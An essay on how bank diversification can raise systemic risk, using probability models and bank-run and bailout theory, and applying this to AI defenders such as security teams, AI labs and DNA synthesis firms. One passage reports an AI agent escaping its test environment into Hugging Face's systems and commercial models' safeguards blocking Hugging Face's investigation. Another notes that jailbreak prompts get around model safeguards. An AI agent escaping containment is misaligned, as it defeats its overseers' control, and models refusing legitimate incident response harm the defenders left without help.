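# Diversification that increases systemic risk in finance, and what it implies for AI defense

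## Bank failure, diversification and the many defenders against AI harm

Diversification spreads an institution's money over several assets, so that a loss on any one of them does limited damage. Systemic risk is the risk that the whole financial system stops working, rather than that a single bank fails. In *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (2010), the economist Wolf Wagner showed that diversification makes each institution less likely to fail but makes systemic crises more likely. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011), Nicholas Beale, David Rand, Martin Nowak and three colleagues explained that the chance of multiple failures can rise if many banks diversify in similar ways. By then, the crisis of 2007–2009 had turned regulators' attention to the soundness of the system as a whole, which they call macroprudential regulation.

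Defense against AI harm now has a similar structure. Many separate organizations protect themselves and others against harm done by or with artificial intelligence, and a good number of them rely on the same models, tools and guidelines. Judging whether the banking result applies to them first requires knowing how a bank fails and what it means for two failures to be independent.

### How a bank fails

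A bank borrows money from depositors and other creditors and lends most of it out again. Its loans and other holdings are its assets, and its debts are its liabilities. The difference between the two is its capital, which belongs to the bank's owners. Money and Banking's *A Primer on Bank Capital* (2014) uses a bank with $100 in assets and $90 in liabilities, which leaves $10 of capital. Suppose some of its borrowers stop paying:

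| | Before losses | After losing $6 | After losing $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $100 | $94 | $88 |
| Liabilities | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| Capital | $10 | $4 | −$2 |

The liabilities stay at $90 because the bank owes its depositors the full amount whatever happens to the loans. The owners therefore take the loss first. A loss of $6 reduces their stake, but the bank keeps operating. A loss of $12 is more than their stake, so the bank owes more than it owns. It is then insolvent and typically fails.

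Banks have little capital relative to their assets. In 2014 the average American commercial bank had assets worth nearly nine times its capital, according to Money and Banking, compared with between 1.8 and 3.5 times for companies outside finance. At nine times, a fall of about 11% in the value of a bank's assets wipes out the owners' stake.

Farag, Harland and Nixon explain in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer, that capital is funding a bank has no obligation to repay, although people often speak of banks "holding" it as if it were cash in a vault. They distinguish the losses a bank expects from those it doesn't. If a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five to default, it can break even by charging everyone slightly more than 5% interest. Capital absorbs the additional losses in worse years. One reason a year can turn out worse, they say, is that the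 bank underestimated how likely many borrowers were to default at the same time.

A bank can also fail by running out of cash. If enough depositors want their money on the same day, the bank must sell assets quickly, probably at poor prices, and the losses reduce its capital. Farag and colleagues note that when one bank fails, depositors elsewhere may conclude that their own bank has made similar loans and will fail next. A bank that resembles a failed one can therefore lose deposits before any of its own loans have gone bad.

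### Failing separately and failing together

Suppose the $100 bank has lent everything to farmers. One year in ten is bad for farming, and in a bad year the bank loses 16% of what it has lent. That $16 loss exceeds its $10 of capital, so the bank fails in 10% of years.

Now suppose the bank lends half its money to farmers and half to shipping companies. Bad years in shipping are as frequent and costly as bad years in farming, but have nothing to do with the weather on farms. A bad year in only one industry costs the bank $8, which it survives. It fails only when both industries have a bad year together, and the chance of that is 10% of 10%, or 1%. Splitting its loans has cut the bank's risk of failure from 10% to 1%.

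The multiplication works only because the two industries are independent, meaning that a bad year for farming makes a bad year for shipping neither more nor less likely. If both depended heavily on the price of fuel, their losses would be correlated, meaning that their bad years would tend to coincide. If the bad years always coincided, the bank would lose $16 one year in ten however it divided its loans.

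The same arithmetic applies to two banks as to two halves of a loan book. Let each bank fail with probability *p*, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures, with 0 for independence and 1 for failures that always coincide. The probability that both fail is then *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%:

| Correlation between failures | Both fail | Exactly one fails | Neither fails |
|---|---|---|---|
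| 0 (independent) | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 85.5% |
| 1 (perfectly correlated) | 10% | 0% | 90% |

The average number of failures is the same in every row, one bank every five years. Correlation changes only how often both banks fail together. The bottom row has the most years with no failure, so it looks better by that measure. An inspector who examined either bank alone would find a 10% risk of failure in all three cases and could not tell which row the pair was in.

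The more banks there are, the more correlation raises the risk that they all fail together. When ten banks each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, all ten fail together one year in ten billion if their failures are independent, and one year in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

### Diversification within a bank, diversity between banks

Suppose two banks each put half their money into farming and half into shipping. Each bank is diversified, but there is no diversity between them because they hold the same assets. If one fails, the other fails in the same year, so neither is left to take over the other's customers. If instead one bank lent only to farmers and the other only to shippers, each would be ten times as likely to fail as a diversified bank, but when one did, the other would usually survive.

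With the numbers used so far, the two mixed banks fail together in 1% of years, as do the two specialists, so the mixed banks' similarity doesn't make joint failure more likely. That result depends on having only one size of loss. If farming loses 24% in a year when shipping breaks even, the farming specialist fails and the shipping specialist survives, but the two mixed banks lose $12 each and both fail.

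Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, drew this distinction between diversification and diversity in a speech during the crisis, *Rethinking the financial network* (2009). He argued that individual firms' attempts to diversify "generated a lack of diversity across the system as a whole." Firms moved into one another's lines of business to spread their risks, and ended up looking alike.

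Two banks can still be both diversified and diverse. If there are four industries to lend to, one bank can split its money between farming and shipping and the other between housing and mining. Rand told the Harvard Gazette, in *A plan for better banking*, that banks should diversify "but in different ways", so that the conditions that make one fail would not make another fail. How far they can do this depends on how many independent investments are available. With only two industries, the more each bank diversifies for its own safety, the more alike the banks become.

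### Who the AI defenders are

Here, an AI defender means an organization that protects itself or others against harm done by or with AI. Three kinds are already at work, and they do quite different jobs.

Corporate and public security teams are the most numerous defenders. Attackers use AI models to find software flaws and write code that exploits them, and security teams use AI models to find the same flaws first. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, describes AI agents that scan new code for weaknesses and fix them, and tools that watch networks for intruders and handle the first response to an attack. The best-known effort is Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. About 50 partners had access in April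 2026, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that roughly 150 more organizations would join. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams as Glasswing Finds 129,000* (2026).

The access seems to have helped. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared the large American technology firms in the project with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. The firms with the model more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, while the number exploited did not change. American and Chinese firms differ in more than their access to one model, so the exact sizes of these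 effects are somewhat uncertain.

AI laboratories are also defenders, because they decide what their models will help with. Companies that sell access to closed models, which customers can use but not download, generally train the models to refuse help with attacks or filter such requests. CSIS calls these constraints fallible. Attackers can sometimes get around them with carefully worded prompts, and users can often remove them from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Laboratories also make exceptions for people they trust. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a program that gives vetted organizations models with reduced safeguards, so that refusals interrupt legitimate security work less often.

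Those interruptions can be serious. Aspen Digital, the technology program of the Aspen Institute, describes a case from July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when an agent escaped the test environment and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate using commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests. The staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own machines. One defender's safeguards had hindered another defender, and the investigation could continue because a different model was available.

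DNA synthesis firms are a less obvious kind of defender. They make strands of DNA to order, and biology laboratories have long bought from them online. Someone could try to order the genetic material of a dangerous virus, and AI may make it easier to know what to order and what to do with it. Firms can guard against this by checking the sequence and the customer. In the United States these checks were voluntary until November 5, 2026, when the government issued a policy for researchers who receive federal money. These researchers must now buy from approved suppliers, who have to verify their customers and screen their orders, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which draws on an account in *Science*. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days and cover sequences of 50 base pairs or more. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but noted that a determined person could order many shorter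 fragments from different suppliers and join them up.

Coverage is still partial. The policy leaves out buyers without federal funding. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI asks Congress to close this gap. The biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio's goal for 2030 is for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

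### Many defenders or one controller

Distributed defense means protection by many separate organizations of this sort, each looking after its own systems, models or orders. The alternative is central control, in which one authority decides who may have a dangerous capability. The United States tried or considered several forms of central control in 2026. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework for the government to review powerful models up to 30 days before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, then lifted them at the end of the month. In July two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a model that could cause catastrophic harm. The two approaches can coexist, and CSIS supports both government review before release and the widest possible spread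 of defensive tools.

Aspen Digital puts much more emphasis on the defenders. It argues that restricting the leading models may achieve little, because British government testers found GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind them. Defenders also have advantages over attackers, including legitimate access to their own systems, large amounts of computing power and far more people, but they need tools and training to use these advantages.

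Distributed defense is also attractive for a statistical reason. When a single authority makes a mistake, everyone who depended on it is exposed at once. With many defenders, an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the next, and those who held out can warn and help the rest. In terms of the ten banks, the hope is that the chance of all the defenders failing together is near the one-in-ten-billion end of the scale. That requires their mistakes to be at least roughly independent, and having many defenders does not make them independent.

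Much of the current effort to help defenders gives them all the same things. Aspen Digital wants the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to publish a catalog of useful models, supporting software and advice. CSIS wants the executive branch to act as a clearinghouse for guidelines and best practices. In October 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation announced a common guide, meant for the open-source world at large, to using AI to find and fix flaws (OpenSSF, 2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends aligning DNA screening with international standards. Any one of these would probably leave the average defender better protected.

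Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, complained that bank regulation encouraged the spread of "best practice" in managing risk. They wrote that, taken to the extreme, this would leave every institution managing risk in the same way and reacting in the same way to a shock. The case for distributed defense against AI harm rests partly on the hope that the defenders will not all fail at once, which may not hold if they all follow the same best practice.

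## How diversification makes each bank safer and joint failure more likely

When losses come in more than one size, as in the last version of the farming and shipping example, two mixed banks can both fail in a year when one of two specialists would have survived. Wagner worked out how often this happens in a model with two banks and two assets, first released as a discussion paper in 2006, before the crisis. Shaffer (1989) had already made the central point in *Pooling intensifies joint failure risk*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia; the published version followed in 1994.

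### Two banks in a unit square

Bank 1 owns asset X and Bank 2 owns asset Y. At the end of the year, each asset is worth something between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the two values are independent. Each bank owes its depositors an amount *d* and fails if its portfolio is worth less than that. If *d* is 0.1, a specialized bank fails in one year out of ten, as the farming bank did.

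We can find the probabilities by drawing a square with sides of length 1, with the value of X along the bottom and the value of Y up the side. Each point in the square is one way the year could turn out. All points are equally likely, so the probability of an outcome is the area of the region where it happens.

Bank 1 fails in a vertical strip along the left edge, 0.1 wide and 1 high. Bank 2 fails in a strip of the same size along the bottom. Each strip has an area of 0.1, so each specialized bank fails 10% of the time. Both banks fail where the strips cross, in a 0.1 by 0.1 square in the bottom-left corner. The square has an area of 0.01, so the banks fail together 1% of the time.

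If the banks swap half their holdings, each owns half of X and half of Y. Both portfolios are then worth (*x* + *y*)/2, and both banks fail when *x* + *y* is below 0.2. That region is a triangle in the corner with two sides of 0.2, so its area is ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. Each bank now fails 2% of the time, down from 10%. But they always fail together, so the probability of joint failure has doubled from 1% to 2%.

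The triangle contains the whole corner square, plus a smaller triangle on either side of it. In a year when X is worth 0.05 and Y is worth 0.5, a bank that owned only X would fail, but the mixed banks each have 0.275 and survive. The mixed banks survive in most of the area of the two strips, which is why each bank becomes so much safer. In a year when X is worth 0.15 and Y is worth only 0.02, a bank that owned only X would survive with 0.05 to spare. The mixed banks each have 0.085, and both fail because the surplus on X is too small to cover the shortfall on Y.

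The direction of the result doesn't depend on all values being equally likely. If both assets are worth less than *d*, any mixture of them is also worth less than *d*. Mixing therefore can't save either bank in a year when both specialists would have failed, and can only add years in which both fail. Cadenas and Gzyl (2021) confirm in *Diversification Can Control Probability of Default or Risk, but Not Both* that the result also holds when returns follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

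### What a joint failure costs

Full diversification can be worse overall only if the harm from bank failures rises faster than the number of failures. If two banks failing together did exactly twice the harm of one bank failing, the expected harm would depend only on the average number of failures, which is 0.2 a year for the specialists and 0.04 for the mixed banks, and full diversification would be much better.

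Two banks failing together probably do more harm than the same two failing separately, because nobody is left to buy their loans or take over their customers. Kobayashi (2013), in *Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems*, adds that banks hoard more cash as failures mount, which leaves companies and households with less credit.

Let a single failure cost 1 and a joint failure cost *C*. The specialists have exactly one failure with probability 2*d*(1 − *d*) and a joint failure with probability *d*², so their expected cost is 2*d*(1 − *d*) + *Cd*². The fully mixed banks have only joint failures, with probability 2*d*², so their expected cost is 2*Cd*². The two are equal when

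*C* = 2(1 − *d*)/*d*,

which is 18 when *d* is 0.1. If a joint failure is worse than 18 single ones, complete specialization beats complete diversification. If it is less bad than that, diversification wins.

Eighteen is a high threshold, and if these were the only two choices, Wagner's result would be mostly a curiosity. But the banks can also swap less than half. If each puts a share *r* of its portfolio into the other's asset, with *r* between *d* and one half, each bank fails with probability *d*²/[2*r*(1 − *r*)], and both fail with probability *d*²/(1 − *r*). With *r* at 20%, Bank 1 fails where 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* is below 0.1, which is a triangle with sides of 0.125 along the *x* axis and 0.5 along the *y* axis and an area of 0.031. Bank 2 fails in the same triangle with the axes swapped, and the two triangles overlap in an area of only 0.0125.

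| Share in the other bank's asset | Each bank fails | Exactly one fails | Both fail | Expected cost when *C* = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 18% | 1% | 0.36 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 1.25% | 0.26 |
| 30% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 0.28 |
| 40% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0.36 |

The first 20% of diversification removes most of a bank's own risk and adds little to the risk of joint failure. The last 30% adds much more to the risk of joint failure while removing little of the bank's own risk. At *C* = 18, no diversification and full diversification have the same expected cost, and banks can reduce that cost by more than a quarter by stopping at about 20%.

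The expected cost stays low in the table because each bank diversifies only partially and keeps a different main asset. If both banks instead hold 80% of X and 20% of Y, each is exactly as diversified as in the 20% row and still fails 3.1% of the time, but they now always fail together. The expected cost rises to 0.56, more than double.

The best share depends on how bad a joint failure is. When *d* is 0.1, the best share is 1/(1 + √(*C* − 1)), which gives one half when *C* is 2, a third when *C* is 5, a quarter when *C* is 10 and a tenth when *C* is 82. Beyond 82, the best share is zero. Full diversification is best only when a joint failure costs no more than two separate ones. This is what Wagner meant by writing that the optimal degree of diversification "may be arbitrarily low".

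### Why each bank goes too far

A bank that cares only about its own survival will choose 50%, since that is where its own risk is lowest. If both banks start at 20% and Bank 1 alone moves to 50%, its chance of failing drops from 3.1% to 2%. But the chance that both fail rises from 1.25% to 1.6%, and the expected cost to society rises from 0.26 to 0.31. Bank 1 gets all the benefit, while Bank 2's customers and the wider economy bear much of the cost. Economists call a cost that falls on others, and so doesn't enter the decision, an externality.

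*Diversification disasters* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion with its own model. The diversification that is best for each institution can be worse for society, and the social optimum has less risk sharing and a lower probability of massive collapses. Banks have other motives for resembling one another, such as the hope of a bailout if many fail at once, but in the two-bank model ordinary prudence is enough to make them alike.

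### Contracts that avoid the trade-off

The proof above covers only plain mixing, in which a bank owns a positive share of each asset. More elaborate contracts can do better. *Securitization and the dark side of diversification* (van Oordt, 2012) shows this for tranching, which cuts an asset into slices that are paid in a fixed order. The senior slice is paid first, and the junior slice gets what is left.

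In the two-bank model, suppose the senior slice of each asset receives the first 0.1 of its value and the junior slice receives the rest. Bank 1 holds the senior slice of X and the junior slice of Y, and Bank 2 holds the other two slices. Bank 1 then fails only if X is worth less than 0.1 and Y's value above 0.1 is too small to cover the shortfall. That happens 1.5% of the time, compared with at least 2% under plain mixing. Both banks fail only when both assets are below 0.1, which still happens 1% of the time. At *C* = 18, the expected cost is 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the best plain mixture.

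The improvement comes from each bank passing on its surplus but none of its shortfall, so a bad year for one asset can't bring down the bank that depends on the other. It also requires both banks to know the exact threshold for failure and to size the slices to match. If they misjudge the threshold or how the assets behave, the guarantee no longer holds.

Cadenas and Gzyl consider a different exception, in which each bank takes a short position in the other's asset, a bet that pays off when the asset's price falls. This makes the banks even less alike than specialists. If each bank shorts the other's asset by half the value of its own funds and puts the proceeds into its own asset, the probability of joint failure falls to 0.67%. But each bank then fails 23% of the time, and the expected cost at *C* = 18 is 0.57, so making banks less alike is only worthwhile up to a point.

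### More banks and more assets

Two banks can fail only singly or together, so two costs are enough. For larger systems, *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* sets the cost of *k* simultaneous failures at *k* to the power *s*. If *s* is 1, five failures cost five times as much as one, whether or not they coincide. If *s* is 4, five simultaneous failures cost 625 times as much as one. The two-bank case with *C* = 18 corresponds to an *s* of about 4.2.

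The study's main simulations have five banks and three assets with heavy-tailed losses, so extreme losses are far more common than under the bell curve. The banks can divide their money among the assets in endless ways, and the expected cost varies widely from one division to another, but two numbers capture most of the variation.

The first is *D*, the average distance between the banks' portfolios. In Kobayashi's formulation, the distance between two banks is the share of its money that one would have to move to match the other. *D* is 0 when all the banks are identical and 1 when no two of them own anything in common. The second is *G*, which measures how far the banks' combined holdings are from an equal split across assets. *D* is 0 both when five banks put all their money into the same asset and when each splits its money equally among all three available assets, but *G* is large in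 the first case and 0 in the second.

The two-bank examples fit this scheme. Two banks that each hold half X and half Y have a distance *D* and an imbalance *G* of 0, and cost 0.36. The best plain mixture has a *D* of about 0.6 and a *G* of 0, and costs 0.26. Two banks that each hold 80% X and 20% Y have a *D* of 0 and a *G* of 0.6, and cost 0.56. So imbalance adds to the cost, and distance reduces it when joint failure is expensive enough.

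Across the study's simulations, *D* and *G* together largely explain the expected cost. This is useful because both can be calculated from the banks' holdings alone, which is why the study suggests that regulators might reward banks for holding portfolios that differ from one another. However, the fit is partly due to the simulation's setup, which fixes in advance which assets are independent and how risky each one is. With real assets, someone has to estimate both, and two portfolios that share no asset may still be exposed to the same risk.

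### Why heavy tails weaken diversification

How much diversification protects a bank depends on how large the losses on a single asset can be. Ibragimov and colleagues found that the size of the externality depends critically on the distribution of the risks. The heaviness of that distribution's tail matters most here.

In a standard description of a heavy tail, the probability that a loss exceeds *x* is proportional to *x* to the power −α, where α is the tail index. Doubling *x* cuts that probability to an eighth if α is 3 but only to a half if α is 1, so a lower index means a heavier tail.

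When tails are heavy, a very large total loss usually comes from one disaster. In *Fat Tails and Diversification*, the physicist Bouchaud contrasts this with thin-tailed risks, where a large total requires many separate losses together. Suppose a bank spreads its money over ten independent assets. For the average loss per asset to exceed some large amount, one asset has to lose more than ten times that amount. Each asset is 10^α times less likely to lose that much than to lose the original amount, but any of the ten could. The bank's risk of a large loss is therefore about 10^(1 − α) times what it would be with a single asset.

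| Tail index α | Risk of a large loss with ten assets, compared with one |
|---|---|
| 3 | one hundredth |
| 1.5 | about one third |
| 1 | the same |
| 0.65 | more than double |

Diversification helps a bank much more under the bell curve. A bank that would fail in 1% of years with one asset would fail about once in ten trillion years with ten.

The table also helps to explain why heavy tails favor diversity between banks. If *n* banks all hold the same mixture of *n* assets, they fail together, at a cost of *n*^*s*. If each bank holds a different asset, there are more failures, but they mostly happen one at a time. As long as failures are rare enough that these specialized banks seldom fail together, identical diversified banks cost about *n*^(*s* − α) times as much on average. They are therefore cheaper if α is greater than *s* and more expensive if α is less than *s*.

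Kobayashi compares the same two extremes using a family of bell-shaped distributions with adjustable tails. With fairly heavy tails, equivalent to an α of 3, full diversity is better for any system of fewer than 30 banks. With normally distributed returns, full diversification is better for any system of more than four banks. The crossing points depend on the assumed cost curve and on how often a single bank fails, but the gap between 4 and 30 shows roughly how much the tail matters.

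*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of the tail index from many fields, and they vary widely. Returns on financial assets typically have an index between 1 and 5, so diversification still makes an individual bank safer, though by much less than the bell curve would suggest. Some other losses have much heavier tails, with an index of about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta and 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents. For banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system failures, the index was below 1 in six of eight lines of business.

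A loss with a tail index of 1 or below has no finite average, so the average of observed losses never settles down, however many years of data one collects. Spreading such risks can harm even the party that does it. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) gives conditions under which a mixture of independent losses of this kind is more likely than a single one to exceed a threshold, whatever the threshold. But in an example with dependent losses from *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026), whether mixing helps or hurts varies with the level of risk one looks at.

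A bank can't lose an infinite amount, and a loan can't lose more than its full value, so the most extreme results are less relevant to ordinary lending than to insurance. They can still apply, because Ibragimov and Walden found that diversification can increase risk even when losses are capped, provided the cap is high enough compared with the number of risks in the portfolio.

### Banks that lend to one another

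So far the banks have affected one another only by owning the same assets. Real banks also lend to one another, so one bank's failure causes losses at others. Kobayashi added interbank lending to a system of five banks and three assets, with *s* at 4 and normally distributed returns. Without lending between the banks, some distance between their portfolios reduced the expected cost, as in the earlier study. The best distance shrank as more banks became connected, and it reached zero when all of them were connected.

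This is because a fully connected system behaves like one big bank. If any failure is likely to spread to everyone, the banks will fail together whatever they own, so the best approach is to make each failure as rare as possible by diversifying fully. The result held when Kobayashi cut lending between banks from four times their capital to an amount equal to their capital. Normally distributed returns favor diversification, so heavier tails might have left some room for banks to hold different portfolios. But the isolated banks in the same experiment had the same returns and still did better when their portfolios differed somewhat.

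Diversity is therefore most valuable where one member's failure doesn't bring down the others. *Financial instability transition under heterogeneous investments and portfolio diversification* (2025) models a market in which banks respond to the safety of a diversified portfolio by borrowing more. Diversification at first makes the market more stable, but beyond a certain point the growing overlap between portfolios lets shocks spread. In Wagner's model, banks owe the same *d* however they invest. If they gave up some of their extra safety by borrowing more, they would fail more often than the 2% in the table, and they would still fail together.

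### The value-at-risk objection

Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, accept Wagner's calculation but dispute the conclusion. They point out that banks and regulators usually measure risk by value at risk rather than by the probability of joint failure. Value at risk is the loss that a position will exceed only with a small, chosen probability. If a bank's one-day value at risk at the 99% level is $1 million, it should lose more than $1 million on only one day in a hundred. Regulators accepted the measure in the mid-1990s as a basis for setting the capital that banks need against market losses. Cadenas and colleagues argue that, by this measure, diversification reduces both individual and systemic risk, which removes the reason for discouraging it.

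Diversification does make a single bank safer, and Wagner would agree. In its worst 5% of years, a specialist bank's asset is worth less than 0.05, which leaves the bank at least 0.05 short of the 0.10 it owes. A half-and-half bank's portfolio is worth less than 0.158 in its worst 5% of years, so at the edge of that range the bank still has 0.058 more than it owes.

Cadenas and colleagues treat the system as the sum of the two banks. If both banks swap the same share, the total is *x* + *y* before and after the swap, since the banks have only exchanged pieces of the same two assets. The probability that the total is less than the 0.2 they jointly owe is 2% in either case. They conclude that equal diversification doesn't make the system more likely to default. They also claim that it lowers the system's value at risk, but their proof compares the value at risk of the total with the sum of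 the two diversified banks' separate values at risk. The total is the same with and without the swap, so its value at risk must be the same too.

Diversification can make joint failure twice as likely without changing the banks' total loss. In the 2% of years represented by the triangle in the unit square, half-and-half banks always fail together. Specialists both fail in only half of that area, the corner square, and in the other half one fails and the other survives. At each point in the triangle, the total loss is the same for both pairs of banks, but how it is divided determines whether a working bank remains.

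The total would be the right quantity if the two banks merged, or if one bank's surplus automatically covered the other's shortfall. It also matters to anyone who pays for the losses, such as an insurer that covers whatever failed banks can't repay their depositors. This insurer would pay an average of 0.01 a year with two specialists but 0.0013 with two half-and-half banks, whose failures are rarer and whose average shortfall is smaller. An insurer that cared only about money would therefore want the banks to diversify fully, while someone who needed at least one bank to be open would want them to stop well short of that.

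## Why institutions choose what others have chosen

A banker who understands Wagner's result has little reason to act on it. Full diversification makes the banker's own bank safer, while most of the added harm from joint failures falls on other people. If one bank alone diversified less, it would keep a higher risk of failing, and the public would get most of the benefit.

### Depositors with money in both banks

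*Inefficient Diversification* (Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2012) finds that banks diversify too much even when one bank's failure doesn't hurt the other, because the externality falls on their depositors.

In the simplest version of the model, each of two banks makes a fixed profit if its investments return more than some threshold, and nothing otherwise. Each bank therefore picks the portfolio that makes its own failure least likely. One depositor has money in both banks and gets much less back from a bank that fails. For example, if a sound bank pays $24.50 and a failed one pays $0.50, the depositor gets $49 when both survive, $25 when one fails and $1 when both fail.

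The depositor is also risk-averse, so an extra dollar matters more when the depositor has few. Taking the square root of the money is a common way to represent this, and it gives 7, 5 and 1. The first failure lowers the depositor's well-being by 2 units and the second lowers it by 4, so a joint failure is three times as bad as a single one. With Wagner's two assets, this depositor would want the banks to stop at a share of about 41%, while the banks prefer 50%.

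The loss from going all the way to 50% is small in this example, about 3% of the expected cost. It grows as depositors become more risk-averse. Deposit insurance would shrink it, since insured depositors get their money back even if both banks fail.

In the full model, the threshold comes from the cost of bank runs. Depositors can withdraw early, and a bank with poor early returns has to sell long-term investments for very little to pay them. Patient depositors expect this and withdraw too, causing a run. If long-term returns are high, a run is very costly to the bank's owners, so they diversify as much as they can to avoid one. Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi prove that, under their conditions, the outcome is inefficient and a regulator could improve on it by restricting the banks' portfolios.

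The proof assumes that the banks draw on the same pool of assets. If each has its own pool, full diversification is best for everyone. The proof also assumes that depositors can't write the bank's investments into their contracts. If banks could commit to a portfolio in advance, they would choose the efficient one. When a bank's expected early returns are well below what it needs, its best chance of avoiding a run is to put everything in one asset. In the version of the model with exponentially distributed returns, this is also best for society.

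Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi contrast their banks with the investors in a later model by Wagner. Those investors get a poor price if they have to sell when others are selling, so they bear part of the cost of failing together. They therefore choose to differ from one another even without a regulator.

### Banks that follow the economy down

*Diversification and Financial Stability* (Tasca and Battiston, Systemic Risk Centre, London School of Economics, 2014) models banks that hold one another's debts as well as outside assets such as mortgages. When a bank's debts grow relative to its assets, the market value of those debts falls, which weakens the banks that own them. The model assumes that the banks are closely connected and have similar portfolios, so they tend to fail together.

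Outside assets rise or fall with the economy, and each also has ups and downs of its own. Spreading money over more assets averages out the individual ups and downs, so a bank's portfolio follows the economy more closely. This protects the bank in an upturn, but in a downturn it removes the chance that one lucky investment will save it. The banks don't know in advance which way the economy will go.

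The paper's formula gives the following figures for a bank that starts three quarters of the way from default to safety, when the economic trend is weak compared with the fluctuations of a single asset:

| Number of assets | Fails in a downturn | Fails in an upturn | Fails overall, if a downturn is 40% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 21% | 24.4% |
| 3 | 37% | 15% | 23.9% |
| 10 | 64% | 3% | 27.7% |
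| 20 | 86% | 0.2% | 34.7% |

Of these four choices, a bank that cares only about itself would choose to hold three assets. A regulator who counts each failure in a downturn as two, because it brings down other banks, would have the bank hold one.

The bank's choice differs from the regulator's because Tasca and Battiston assume that society's loss in a downturn is some multiple of the bank's own. Any multiple above one makes the banks over-diversified, so the paper only weakly supports the claim that real banks diversify too much. Its more useful result, in the middle of the table, is that diversification makes failures rarer in good times and concentrates them in bad times, when other banks are failing too. This result also depends on the banks choosing their portfolios before the trend appears and not changing them afterwards.

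### Rescue is likelier in company

In these models, similarity is a side effect of caution. Banks may also want to resemble one another because governments are more likely to rescue them if many fail at once.

Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) explain why in *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures*. If only a few banks fail, the survivors have enough cash to buy them at a fair price, and the government doesn't need to intervene. As more banks fail, there are more for sale and fewer survivors to buy them, so prices fall. Eventually prices are low enough to attract outside investors, who are worse at running banks. The government then does less damage by rescuing some of the failed banks than by letting outsiders buy them all.

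Each bank in the model can lend to a common industry or to one that only it can reach. The industries are equally risky and independent. Suppose each bank fails 10% of the time, a survivor gains $20 million by buying a failed rival cheaply, and a rescue when both fail leaves each bank's owners with a business worth $60 million. Counting only these two benefits, each bank's expected gain in millions of dollars is:

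| | Bank 2 lends to the common industry | Bank 2 lends to its own industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank 1 lends to the common industry** | 6 each | 2.4 each |
| **Bank 1 lends to its own industry** | 2.4 each | 2.4 each |

If both choose the common industry, they fail together 10% of the time and collect the $60 million. In the other three cells they fail together only 1% of the time, and each has a 9% chance of being the survivor that buys its rival. Neither bank can lose by choosing the common industry. With two banks, the choice depends only on whether a rescue is worth more to the owners than a cheap purchase, and not on the chance of failure.

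If the government never rescued anyone, the 6 would become 0 and each 2.4 would become 1.8, and the banks would prefer to differ. But a promise never to rescue is hard to believe, because breaking it will be the better policy once many banks have failed. The government could instead take most of the owners' shares in exchange for a rescue. That weakens the banks' motive to be alike, but owners with too small a stake may run the bank badly afterwards. Acharya and Yorulmazer prefer that the government lend to the surviving banks so that they can buy more of the failed ones, which makes it more profitable to survive when others fail.

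Acharya and Yorulmazer, in *Too many to fail*, find that small banks have a stronger incentive to herd than large banks. A very large bank may expect a rescue even if it fails alone.

*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models the rescue as low interest rates. A central bank can't lower rates for only one troubled bank. Low rates also finance bad projects elsewhere and damage the central bank's credibility, and this harm is about the same however many banks it is saving. The central bank therefore lowers rates only when enough banks are in trouble. A bank that gets into trouble alone gets no help, so each bank chooses risks that would get it into trouble at the same time as the others.

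In Farhi and Tirole's model, bankers' expectations about the central bank can be self-fulfilling. If bankers expect it to be tough, they keep enough cash to survive a crisis, and it has no reason to cut rates. If they expect it to be soft, they keep none, and it has little choice but to cut rates. A cautious bank then earns less than its rivals and gets nothing for its caution. As Farhi and Tirole put it, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." Breaking large banks into smaller ones wouldn't help in this model, since the small ones would make the same choices.

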